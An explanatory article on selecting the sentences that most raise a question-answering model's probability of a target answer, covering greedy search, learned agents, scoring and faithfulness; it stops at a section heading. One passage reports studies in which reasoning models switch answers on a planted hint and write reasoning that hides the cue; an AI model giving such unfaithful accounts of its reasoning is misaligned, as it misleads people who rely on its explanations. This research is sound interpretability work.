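# Selecting the evidence that most raises a question-answering model's probability of an answer

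## Reading-comprehension models and the search for supporting sentences

In machine reading comprehension, a program receives a passage and a question, often with a short list of possible answers, and has to give the correct answer. Teachers set the same kind of test for language learners, and researchers have taken whole collections of questions from school examinations.

Evidence selection starts with a fixed answer and looks for the sentence that makes the model most confident of it when the model gets that sentence in place of the whole passage. Repeating this step builds up a small set of sentences. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) gave the idea this form in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. In the paper, the question-answering model is the judge, and the programs that pick sentences are agents that try to convince it. A sentence convinces the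 judge of an answer to the extent that it raises the probability the judge assigns to that answer. The answer fixed at the start is the target answer, which may be wrong and may differ from the one the judge would choose.

People want supporting sentences for two different purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to spare readers the rest of a long document, and the other is to find out why the model answered as it did.

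### From a passage to a probability

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) includes a story about the origin of the postage stamp, set when the receiver had to pay the postage. A mailman brings a letter to a girl called Alice Brown, who looks at the envelope and hands it back, saying that she does not have enough money. After a gentleman pays for her, she explains that she did not need the letter because her fiancé had marked the envelope with a cross to show that he was well and a circle to show that he had found work. One of the exam questions is why she handed the letter back. The options are that she did not know whose letter it was, that she had no money for the postage, that she did not want to open it, and that she already knew what it said. The last option is correct, although the second matches what she tells the mailman.

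A judge gives each option i a score L(i), a number with no fixed range, which training pushes up for options that fit. The strongest judges in the 2019 experiments were versions of BERT, a language model from Google. To score an option, BERT takes in the passage, the question and that option as one string of text and turns the string into a series of vectors; the score is the product of the first vector with a vector of learned weights. A function called softmax then turns the scores of all n options into probabilities:

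p(i) = exp(L(i)) / [exp(L(1)) + exp(L(2)) + … + exp(L(n))]

Suppose that on the full story the four options get the scores −1, 1, 0 and 2 (all numbers in the worked examples are invented). Their exponentials are about 0.37, 2.72, 1.00 and 7.39, which add up to 11.48, so the probabilities are 0.03, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.64, and the judge picks the correct answer. If we then give the judge only the sentence in which Alice says that she cannot pay, and the scores become −1, 3, −1 and 1, the probability of the "no money" option rises from 0.24 to 0.85 and that of the correct answer falls to 0.12. This sentence is therefore an excellent choice for someone whose target answer is "no money".

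The usual notation is p(a | E, q), the judge's probability of answer a to question q when it sees only the sentences in the evidence set E. Because the judge uses a softmax, the probabilities always add up to one, even if E is empty or has nothing to do with the question. They depend only on the differences between the answers' scores, so adding five to every score changes nothing. A sentence can therefore raise an answer's probability just by lowering the scores of its rivals, and the size of that effect depends on which rivals are listed.

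### RACE, DREAM and HotpotQA

The stamp story comes from RACE, a dataset of 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, one of them correct. Lai and colleagues had crowd workers label a sample of 500 questions. The workers judged that about 59% required reasoning beyond matching or paraphrasing a sentence, and that about 26% required combining several sentences.

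*DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) contains 10,197 questions about 6,444 dialogues, taken from English examinations for Chinese learners. Each question has three answer options. Speakers spread information over several turns, and about 85% of the questions need more than one sentence to answer. In one dialogue, a woman mentions that tomorrow is Christmas Day and a man mentions that his birthday is in two days. The question is the date of his birthday, which can only be worked out from both remarks.

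*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a collection of about 113,000 questions without answer options. Crowd workers were shown pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked to write questions that need facts from both, and to identify the sentences that settle the answer. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other names Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun.

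The 2019 judge models were only moderately accurate on the two exam datasets. Perez and colleagues report that, given the full passage, the smaller BERT judge answered 65.4% of RACE test questions and 61.0% of DREAM questions correctly, and the larger one 69.4% and 64.9%. Guessing would give 25% and 33.3%, and the estimated ceilings for people are 94.5% and 98.6%. They also tried much cruder judges that only compare the words of the passage with those of the options, and these scored between 30% and 33% on RACE. A sentence that these experiments identify as strong evidence is therefore strong according to a model that got roughly a third of the RACE questions wrong, or roughly two thirds if it only compared words.

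### Changing the input and watching the output

Selecting evidence in this way is a perturbation method. It involves changing the input, running the model again and measuring how the output changes, rather than inspecting the model's internal weights. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods all withhold part of the input and record the effect. Methods for images differ in how they withhold pixels, with some painting them grey and others blurring them. Sentences look easier to withhold because deleting one still leaves a text, though that text may be unlike those the model was trained on.

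There are two natural places to start. One can begin with the full passage S and take away a single sentence s, which researchers call leave-one-out, or begin with no passage at all and put s in:

removal score = p(a | S, q) − p(a | S without s, q)

addition score = p(a | s alone, q) − p(a | no passage, q)

These two methods measure different things. Suppose one passage states the decisive fact twice, in s and again further down, while another splits it between s and a second sentence, as HotpotQA questions do. The probabilities below are invented to show what one might expect from a sensible judge.

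| What the judge sees | Fact stated twice | Fact split over two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Passage without s | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| s alone | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| No passage | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Removal score of s** | **0.02** | **0.55** |
| **Addition score of s** | **0.60** | **0.05** |

In the repetitive passage, s gets a low removal score because another sentence states the same fact. In the split passage, s gets a low addition score because it contains only half of the fact, which barely changes the judge's probability of the answer. Both scores are correct, but the addition score measures whether s is enough without the rest of the passage, while the removal score measures whether the rest is enough without s. Perez and colleagues start with no sentences and add them, so their method has the weakness shown in the last column. A sentence that helps only in combination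 with others can seem useless when it is added first.

Recent work often tests the same selection of evidence in two ways, by removing it and by keeping nothing else. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measure a language model's accuracy with no context, with the full context, with the top-ranked segments removed, and with only those segments.

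### Faithful and plausible explanations

A sentence that raises the judge model's probability of an answer may or may not seem to a person like a good reason for that answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whatever the model did, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

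Current language models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, can give explanations that are convincing without being faithful. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) adds to multiple-choice questions the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. Suppose the model then switches to X, and its written reasoning argues for X from the facts of the question without mentioning the professor. A reader may find the argument sound, but it is unfaithful because the model would have answered differently without the remark. We know this by perturbation, which here means running the question with and without the remark. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that cues pointing to a particular answer made reasoning models switch to it around 10% to 30% of the time, while chance variation and sensitivity to wording accounted for switches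 in about 1% to 5% of cases. A switch makes the explanation unfaithful only if the explanation leaves out the cue that caused it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since people who approve of an explanation are reporting on its plausibility. So if people who read a selected sentence tend to choose the target answer, the sentence is plausible evidence, but we still don't know why the judge answers as it does. Moreover, when an agent selects evidence for each of the four options in a RACE question, at most one of the four selections supports the answer that the judge gives on the full passage. The other three cannot explain that answer, however persuasive they are.

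*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would ever be strictly faithful, and wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

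### From rationales to a judge

Explaining a prediction by quoting the input predates BERT. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together: a generator that selects words from a text and an encoder that makes the prediction from those words alone. The training penalised wrong predictions, long selections and selections broken into scattered words. One task was to predict a beer review's ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell. The system might justify five stars for appearance with the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". It was trained without examples of which phrases to pick, yet 96% of the words it selected for appearance fell within sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. Such a rationale has a clear advantage as an explanation because the encoder sees only the selected words, but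 the model must be built this way from the start.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) studied existing models by erasing a word from a film review and measuring the relative change in the log-probability of the correct sentiment. Some words lowered that probability. One negative review called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance, and the model did better when "revelatory" was erased. They also trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal flips the model's decision.

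In *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019) applied deletion to question answering by removing one fact at a time from a model's store. To test the method, they mixed in fake facts, made by swapping names in another question's facts, and checked whether the top-ranked fact was real. It was real for 97% of 2,661 questions, compared with 80% for the best ranking based on the model's own attention weights. The test was easy to pass, though, since a fact picked at random was real 55% of the time. This leave-one-out method is still used on today's language models, and researchers are trying to reduce the computation it takes, because a long prompt needs one run of the model for every piece removed. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), who cite Li's paper for the method, proved that under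 a certain smoothness condition the number of runs needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the length of the prompt.

Perez and colleagues took from Lei's group the aim of finding a subset of the text that is sufficient on its own, but they did not change the predictor during the search. They first train a judge model to answer exam questions from full passages, then search for sentences. Each possible answer, not just the one the judge predicts, gets its own agent, which looks for text in the passage that will raise the judge's probability of that answer. This text may differ from what the judge used to make its prediction. They remark that the setup can be seen as a form of debate, with several parties defending different positions.

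That shift requires data in which an agent can find evidence for more than one answer. Otherwise its success depends mostly on which answer it was assigned, rather than on its skill at finding evidence. Examinations suit this purpose because teachers write the wrong options to tempt students who have half understood the text, such as those who misread Alice's remark about money. In preliminary experiments on SQuAD, a collection in which the answer is always a span of the passage, Perez and colleagues found that agents could learn to convince the judge only of the correct answer, though they give no figures. To explain this, they cite an estimate that 5% to 20% of questions in such collections have only one candidate answer, as when a question asks "when" and the passage contains a single date. This may be part of the reason, but it is unlikely to be all of it, because at least 80% of the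 questions still have more than one candidate answer.

People can also sometimes rule out the teachers' wrong options without reading the passage. When shown only a RACE question and its options, people picked the correct answer 52.5% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. On DREAM, the figure was 43.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

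## How evidence is selected one sentence at a time

For a question q and a target answer a, the aim is to find the evidence set E that makes the judge most confident of a:

best E = argmax p(a | E, q), over all sets E of sentences from the passage

"Argmax" means whichever set gives the largest value. A passage of 18 sentences has 262,144 possible sets, counting the empty one, and one would have to run the judge on all of them to be certain of the best. Perez and colleagues settle for a greedy rule, which adds one sentence at a time and never takes one back:

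next sentence = argmax p(a | E + s, q), over all sentences s in the passage

The judge receives the chosen sentences in passage order, whatever order the agent picked them in. The passage is split into sentences crudely, at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, including the full stop in "Mr."

The agent may pick a sentence that is already in E, which leaves E unchanged. From the second step on, it can therefore always keep the current probability, so the probability cannot fall. At the first step, E is empty, so the agent must add a sentence even if every sentence in the passage makes the target answer less likely than it was with no passage at all. In that case, it picks the one that lowers the probability least. Once reselecting a sentence is the best move, the next step repeats the same comparison, so the search is over even if the agent has turns left.

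### A worked example

Suppose an exam question asks why a concert started late, and the target answer is that the pianist's train was delayed. The other options are that the piano needed tuning, that the lights failed and that the pianist felt ill. The passage contains these four sentences (the passage and all the probabilities are invented):

- s1: The concert was meant to begin at half past seven.
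- s2: The pianist did not reach the hall until half past eight.
- s3: She had been stuck outside Leeds since four.
- s4: The audience had waited an hour for her to arrive.

| Evidence so far | Add s1 | Add s2 | Add s3 | Add s4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.25) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.41 | s2 |
| s2 (0.55) | 0.58 | – | 0.81 | 0.57 | s3 |
| s2 and s3 (0.81) | 0.80 | – | – | 0.79 | stop |

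The agent takes s2 first and then s3. Adding either of the remaining sentences would lower the probability slightly, so it stops at 0.81.

On its own, s4 is the second-best sentence, with a gain of 0.16. Once s2 has been selected, the gain of s4 falls to 0.02, because the pianist's late arrival is in both sentences. The gain of s3 rises from 0.03 to 0.26, because without s2 it is unclear who "she" is or what her being stuck has to do with the concert.

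Greedy selection is still a common way to choose text for a language model's prompt, often with a score that takes less computation than the model's own probability. In *AdaGReS* (2025), the gain of a piece of text is its similarity to the question minus a penalty for its similarity to the pieces already chosen, and selection stops when no gain is positive or the prompt is full. Such a score would lower the gain of s4 once s2 was chosen. But it could not raise the gain of s3 as other sentences were added, because the similarity of s3 to the question is fixed and the penalty can only grow (assuming that no similarity is negative). The judge's probability can reflect that two sentences belong together because the judge reads them together, but the judge must then be run for every candidate.

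### The number of queries

A query is one run of the judge on one candidate set. The RACE passages that Perez and colleagues used in their tests with people averaged 18.2 sentences. Picking three sentences from 18 greedily takes 18 + 17 + 16 = 51 queries, while trying every possible group of three takes 816. For 98 sentences, the figures are 291 and 152,096. Greedy selection needs far fewer queries, but it may miss the best three sentences.

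With a BERT judge, each query takes one run of the network per answer option, so 51 queries on a four-option question take 204 runs. Each query returns the probabilities of all four answers, so the four agents can share the 18 queries of the first step. If their sets then differ, each agent needs its own 33 queries for the next two picks. The whole question then takes 150 queries, instead of the 204 needed if each agent made all 51 separately.

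Other methods need fewer runs because they don't test each sentence at each step. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, show a language model random subsets of the sentences and fit a linear formula that predicts the probability of the model's response from which sentences are present. In one example, 32 runs are enough for a text of 98 sentences. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use the results so far to choose the next subset. On 200 HotpotQA questions, with 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B for each, their top-ranked sentence was an annotated supporting fact 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP, an older method that samples subsets without learning from earlier results.

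Both methods give each sentence a single weight. In the concert example, s3 adds 0.03 alone and 0.26 after s2. No single weight can express both values, and a fitted formula would give s3 a weight between the two. Pan and colleagues point out that their method also records how the estimated weights vary together, which reveals sentences that can substitute for each other. Greedy selection uses more queries but measures each gain with the already chosen sentences present.

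### Probability, gain and log-odds

Within one step, an agent gets the same ranking whether it ranks sentences by the resulting probability or by the gain, because the gain is the new probability minus the current probability, and the current probability is the same for every candidate. Ranking by the logarithm of the new probability, or by any other increasing function of it, also gives the same ranking.

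The choice of scale matters when comparing gains across questions or averaging them over a dataset. For example, one sentence might raise the probability of its target answer from 0.50 to 0.59, while another, for a different question, raises it from 0.90 to 0.99. Both gains are 0.09. A common alternative scale is the log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale the first sentence adds 0.36 and the second adds 2.40, because the odds go from 1:1 to about 1.4:1 for the first and from 9:1 to 99:1 for the second. The plain logarithm of the probability reverses the order, with gains of 0.17 for the first sentence and 0.10 for the second. Any claim about which sentence in a dataset is most convincing therefore needs to specify the scale.

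Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their formula to log-odds for a practical reason: a sum of weights can come out above 1 or below 0, which no probability can. For judges that use a softmax there is also a closer connection to the underlying scores:

log-odds of a = L(a) − log[sum of exp(L(i)) over the other answers i]

A gain in log-odds is the rise in the target's own score minus the rise in the combined score of its rivals. Suppose all four answers have a score of 2, and a sentence cuts the three rivals to 0 without changing the target's score. The target's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.71, and its log-odds rise by exactly 2, only because the judge's scores for the alternatives fell. That may be a good reason to choose the target in an exam, but it is a poor reason to say the sentence supports the target.

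Ranking by the raw score L(a) gives different choices. If a second sentence raises the target's score from 2 to 3 and leaves the rivals at 2, it ranks higher on raw score but raises the probability only to 0.48. Perez and colleagues' agents for BERT judges maximise the probability, while their agents for the judges that only compare words maximise the raw score. For those judges, the raw score measures how similar the sentence is to the answer option or, in one version, to the question and option together. Comparing the two kinds of agent therefore also means comparing two objectives.

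### Search agents and learned agents

A search agent applies the greedy rule directly by trying every sentence on the judge and keeping the one with the best result. It has no parameters of its own, so it needs no training, but it has to run the judge for every new question.

A learned agent replaces those queries with a prediction. Perez and colleagues train a second network, with the same architecture as the smaller BERT judge, to read the whole passage and produce one number for each sentence at the position where the sentence ends. One network serves all the answer options, with an on-off signal marking the option it has to support. They tried three training targets, shown here with the values that the first step of the concert example would supply:

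| What the agent predicts | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search agent's choice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cross-entropy |
| The probability p | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.41 | Mean squared error |
| The gain | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.16 | Mean squared error |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the correct choice. If the agent gives s2 a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, however it divides the remaining 0.4. This target discards the information that s4 came second and s3 last. The other two targets keep it, and since they differ only by the starting probability of 0.25, agents that predicted them perfectly would rank the sentences identically. But an agent that predicts p also has to learn to estimate the probability that the judge gives the answer before reading anything. If it overestimates every value by 0.10, it ranks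 the sentences correctly but still has a squared error of 0.01 per sentence.

All three targets are computed from the judge's output, which can show how a sentence affects the probability of any answer, right or wrong, so they don't require the answer key. Training the judge requires labelled questions, but the agents can then train on any number of unlabelled ones, including questions about texts unlike those the judge learned from. In one set of experiments, the judge learned from the shortest passages in RACE, about a tenth of the collection, and the learned agents trained on all of it without labels. Querying the judge takes the most time. With 18 sentences per passage, preparing targets for 10,000 questions takes 180,000 queries.

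To reduce that computation, Perez and colleagues compute targets for the first step only and use the agent's first-step predictions for all later steps. They found this effective, but it removes the part of the greedy rule that accounts for earlier choices. In the concert example, even an agent with perfect predictions would rank s2 first and s4 second. Those two sentences would bring the judge's probability of the answer to 0.57, while the search agent's two bring it to 0.81. The shortcut doesn't affect selections of a single sentence, which most of the 2019 tests used.

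Newer selectors also learn to predict each sentence's effect, but with targets that avoid some of this problem. The selector in *EnComp* (2026) reads the full passage once and estimates how much removing each sentence would change whether the passage answers the question. With this target, s3 can get credit for completing s2, though s2 may lose some because s4 repeats it. *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) trains small selectors on whole sets instead of single pieces. In its artificial tasks, one record points to a second, which points to a third that holds the answer, and Allchin uses masking to check that the set is enough for the model to answer. Selectors trained on these sets kept the model's accuracy at 99% or better when only three of 32 blocks of text remained visible. With selectors trained to imitate the model's attention weights, accuracy ranged from 36% to 98%, and the poor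 selectors tended to drop the middle record.

Allchin's targets are more demanding than the 2019 targets. They depend on the correct answer, and mostly on knowing in advance which records form the chain. However, he also gives a procedure that recovers the sets from masking alone and does nearly as well on these tasks.

### Scoring an answer in free text

The BERT judges had an output layer made for scoring options. A current language model produces a probability for the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and the probability of a longer answer is the product over its tokens t1, …, tT. In logarithms:

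log p(answer) = log p(t1 | E, q) + log p(t2 | E, q, t1) + … + log p(tT | E, q, t1, …, tT−1)

To compute this, one appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once and reads the probability of each answer token. The model does not have to generate the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses this calculation to score correct answers that a model never produced. The calculation works equally well for a wrong target answer.

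These probabilities are spread over every possible text, so those of the listed options are small and do not add up to one. Ding (2026), in *JET*, divides each option's probability by the total for all the options, which turns 0.06 and 0.02 into 0.75 and 0.25. The result depends on which options are listed, as it does with a softmax judge. Adding a paraphrase of the losing option, also with a probability of 0.02, lowers the winner from 0.75 to 0.60 even though the evidence has not changed.

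Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to score lower. To correct for this, many researchers divide the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens. In an invented example, a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and a six-token answer has 0.6 at every position. The products are 0.10 and about 0.047, so the short answer gets 0.68 after normalising over the two. If the average log-probabilities are exponentiated and normalised instead, the long answer gets 0.65.

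Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, found that the choice between sums and averages can decide which model seems to have the more trustworthy probabilities. They had 7-billion-parameter Mistral models sort sentences from medical abstracts into five classes whose names were three to five tokens long. Switching from sums to averages nearly tripled BioMistral's calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its actual rate of correct answers) and more than halved another model's, which reversed their order. Their accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. They note that only the sum, once normalised, is the model's own distribution over the five names, and that the average is a rule of thumb. The average can also overcorrect for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that, after the early stages of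 training, two-token verbs always had a higher average than the one-token forms they competed with.

When one scores only the target answer, summing over its tokens and averaging over them select the same sentence, because the answer's length is the same for every candidate. The choice between sum and average matters when the calculation includes rival answers, or when one compares target answers of different lengths.

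Another way to avoid the issue is to label the options A to D in the prompt and score only the letter. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares this format with others. This format is the closest to the four-option judge of 2019, and one run of the model gives the probabilities of all four letters.

Scoring a supplied answer requires the probability of each of its tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has these, and Ding ran models of up to 35 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card. OpenAI documents an option that returns log-probabilities for the text the model writes, which can be enough for answer letters but does not cover an arbitrary answer that the user supplies. Even for letters, a commercial service may return only the few most probable tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses the top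 five, and if the valid answers among them cover less than 0.90 of the probability, it excludes the case from analyses that need the whole distribution. When an agent is assigned an unlikely answer, that answer's letter will often be missing from such a list, which shows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning differs from one run to the next. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning texts z that the model might produce:

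p(a | E, q) = sum over z of p(z | E, q) × p(a | z, E, q)

Nobody can list all the possible texts, so researchers sample them, and the simplest estimate is the fraction of runs that end in the target answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses 16 runs for each estimate, while Macar, Bogdan and colleagues use 100 in *Thought Branches* (2025). They had a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters answer each exam question 100 times with a hint in the prompt and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's share by at least 10 percentage points. The difference between the two shares estimates the gain from adding that single sentence.

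Sampling makes greedy selection much less dependable. Estimating a probability p from K runs gives a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/K]. In the first step of the concert example, s2 leads s4 by 0.14. With ten runs for each sentence, the standard error of that difference is 0.22, so the agent would often take s4 first. With 100 runs it is 0.07, but picking three sentences from 18 then requires 5,100 reasoned answers. Sampling also removes the guarantee that the probability never falls, because the highest of 18 noisy estimates is likely to be inflated by chance. The problem is worst for unlikely target answers. An answer with a probability of 0.01 fails to appear in 16 runs about 85% of the time, and the agent then cannot distinguish a sentence that helps a little from one that does nothing.

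If token probabilities are also available, one can sample several reasoning texts, compute the probability of the target answer after each, and average the results. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) builds on such averages, in which many reasoning texts can each add to an answer's probability. For the same number of independent runs, the average is never noisier than counting answers, and it can register small probabilities. The advantage shrinks if the reasoning texts already determine the answer, since the probability after each is then close to 0 or 1. Ding's system uses less computation by generating one reasoning text and scoring all the options after it, but its result depends on which text it generates.

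Counting answers requires only sending prompts and reading replies, which is all that some leading models allow. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series that reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to OpenAI's developer guide *gpt 6 astra*, users cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, although they can in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that these models returned no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had.

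In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) show a model different subsets of the evidence for a question, sample ten answers for each subset and record how many are correct. For a newborn with a blocked bowel, Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in two of ten answers from the history alone, in four when it also had the X-ray, and in all ten with the biopsy as well. They then train an estimator to predict these success rates from the evidence without generating an answer, which takes less compute than sampling.

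The estimator can be a different model from the one that answers. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, trained only on Kimi K2.6's success rates, predicted them with a squared error at least as low as Kimi's when it was trained to predict its own. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen did clearly worse. Unlike the learned agents of 2019, these estimators need an answer key for training, because they predict how often the answer is correct. Counting how often a chosen target answer appears would remove that requirement, but would still take ten sampled answers for every subset.

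## From one sentence to a chain of evidence

Some questions can't be answered from a single sentence. One exam-style science question is about what forms when rivers flow over rocks, and the answer is soil. This follows from "Rivers erode the rocks they flow over" and "soil is formed by rocks eroding" together, but neither sentence alone links rivers to soil. Jhamtani and Clark (2020) give this example in *Learning to Explain* and call a group of sentences a valid chain if a person would reasonably conclude the answer from it.

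A chain is a group of sentences that jointly support an answer. *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains* (Chen, Lin and Durrett, 2019) uses the word for a sequence in which each sentence leads to the next. To find the government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, a reader first finds a sentence that names Shirley Temple and then looks for one about her career. The judge described so far receives its sentences in passage order, so its probabilities depend only on which sentences are in the chain.

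### A pair that greedy selection misses

Suppose a question asks on which day a museum closes early. The options are Monday, Thursday, Friday and Saturday, the target answer is Thursday, and the passage has three sentences (the passage and all the probabilities are invented):

- a: The museum closes early on market day.
- b: The town has a concert on Monday, a market on Thursday, a film on Friday and a fair on Saturday.
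- c: A school party visited the museum last Thursday.

| Sentences shown | Probability of "Thursday" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| a | 0.26 |
| b | 0.25 |
| c | 0.45 |
| a and b | 0.95 |
| a and c | 0.46 |
| b and c | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.94 |

Sentence a names no day and sentence b names all four, so the judge can't determine the answer from either one alone. Sentence c is irrelevant to closing times but misleading, because it contains both "museum" and "Thursday". With two picks, greedy selection takes c and then a, which gives the answer a probability of 0.46, while a and b together would have given 0.95.

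A third pick would add b and bring the probability to 0.94, but the evidence set would then be the whole passage, including the decoy. In a longer passage, even three picks might not be enough, because once c is chosen, a adds only 0.01, and many irrelevant sentences might each add 0.02 and be picked before a.

Trying every pair would find a and b, but trying every combination soon takes too many queries as chains get longer. Beam search takes fewer queries than that and keeps several partial sets at each step instead of one. If it keeps two here, it keeps c and a at the first step and finds b at the second. But it keeps a only because a scored 0.01 higher than b and there were no other candidates. Chen and colleagues keep five chains in their beam search, and they rank them with a network trained to extract chains rather than with the judge's probability of an answer.

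### Diminishing gains and the guarantee they give

Greedy selection has a well-known guarantee for functions with diminishing gains, which mathematicians call submodular. A function f of sets is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

f(A + s) − f(A) ≥ f(B + s) − f(B), whenever A is a subset of B and s is not in B

Sentences that repeat each other behave like this, as s2 and s4 did in the concert example.

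*SAVER* (2026), a system that picks images to help extract information from text, relies on the guarantee. If f is submodular and never falls when an item joins the set, greedy selection of k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best k items, counting the empty set as zero. The proof compares the current greedy set with the best set:

1. Adding all k items of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best value.
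2. Because gains diminish, the separate gains of those k items add up to at least the gap, so at least one item closes 1/k of it.
3. Greedy selection takes the item with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap.
4. After k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, and this is never more than 1/e.

If the guarantee held, at most a quarter of the gap would remain after two picks. In the museum example, the best pair raises the probability by 0.70, so greedy selection would have to raise it by at least 0.525. It raises it by only 0.21. The guarantee does not apply here because the judge's probability violates both conditions. The gain from b grows from 0 to 0.69 once a is present, and adding c to a and b lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94.

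One response is to use a score that does have diminishing gains, as *SAVER* does with a score built from similarities. Under such a score, b cannot gain extra value by completing a. *PC-SubMax* (2026), a method for shortening prompts, accounts for completion before selection starts. It appends the sentences found so far to the question and measures how much more relevant each remaining sentence becomes. Appending a to the museum question would add the word "market", which makes b more relevant. *PC-SubMax* explores these sequences of sentences with a beam search, then keeps the resulting scores fixed during selection.

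Greedy selection can also work well without the guarantee. *AIM-CoT* (2025), which uses it in a system that reasons about images and text, reports that its measure of information gain was close to submodular in experiments. Greedy selection can still fail when pieces of evidence complement each other, but how often this happens depends on the model and the texts and has to be measured.

### How close greedy selection comes to the smallest set

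Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, measured the shortfall for single words. Their model was GPT-2 Large, a language model that predicts the next word of a text. They looked for the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still make the same prediction:

best S = argmin |S|, over all sets S of earlier words for which argmax p(w | S) = y

Here |S| is the number of words in S, w ranges over all possible next words, and y is the word the model predicts from the full text. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as texts get longer.

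Their greedy version starts with the word just before the prediction, which GPT-2 needs to predict anything. It then repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of y, stopping once y is the model's top prediction. Perez and colleagues' agents apply the same rule to sentences, but they can be assigned any answer, and they keep raising its probability even after it has become the model's top answer.

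The test prompts contained a key word, an irrelevant aside and a gap to fill. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a terrifying dream about a grandmother, and is staying in the capital, which the model correctly names as Tokyo. Vafa and colleagues first retrained the model to cope with incomplete texts. They then tried to find the smallest set by exhaustive search on 50 of their 175 prompts, and completed the search for the 40 whose smallest set had at most six tokens. On those 40, the greedy sets averaged 1.2 times the smallest size, compared with 2.6 times for the best alternative, which added words in order of the model's attention weights.

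Greedy selection did well here, but these were the easiest prompts. The exhaustive search could not finish on prompts where the smallest set is large, and more words are needed in combination.

All the greedy sets contained the key word, but only 43% were free of words from the aside. No other method exceeded 13%. So even though the greedy sets were nearly minimal, more than half included at least one word that had nothing to do with the answer, like sentence c in the museum example.

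The greedy sets also matched human choices best in a separate test on 107 story passages, in which one person ranked the words and another guessed the ending from as few of them as possible. People needed 6.0 words on average, and the greedy method needed 17.9 tokens. After five tokens, however, the ranking by attention weights agreed better with the human choices. It fell behind later because it needed 48.7 tokens on average before the model made the right prediction.

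Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, repeated the test with the aside on a smaller GPT-2 of 354 million parameters. Their own method replaces random words with another language model's guesses and updates each word's importance according to how far the probability of the prediction falls. The results were mixed:

| Method | Sets with the key word | Sets free of the aside |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100% | 66.7% |
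| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59.2% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% |

Gradient SHAP uses the model's gradients, and attention rollout combines attention weights across layers. Attention rollout has the best result in the last column, but it missed the key word in almost two thirds of the prompts. For each prompt, Zhao and Shan gave every method the number of words that greedy search had needed, which they acknowledge favours greedy search. Even so, their method avoided the aside slightly more often than greedy search did, though it sometimes missed the key word. The 66.7% cannot be read as an improvement on the earlier 43%, because the models and prompts differed.

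### Scoring whole chains

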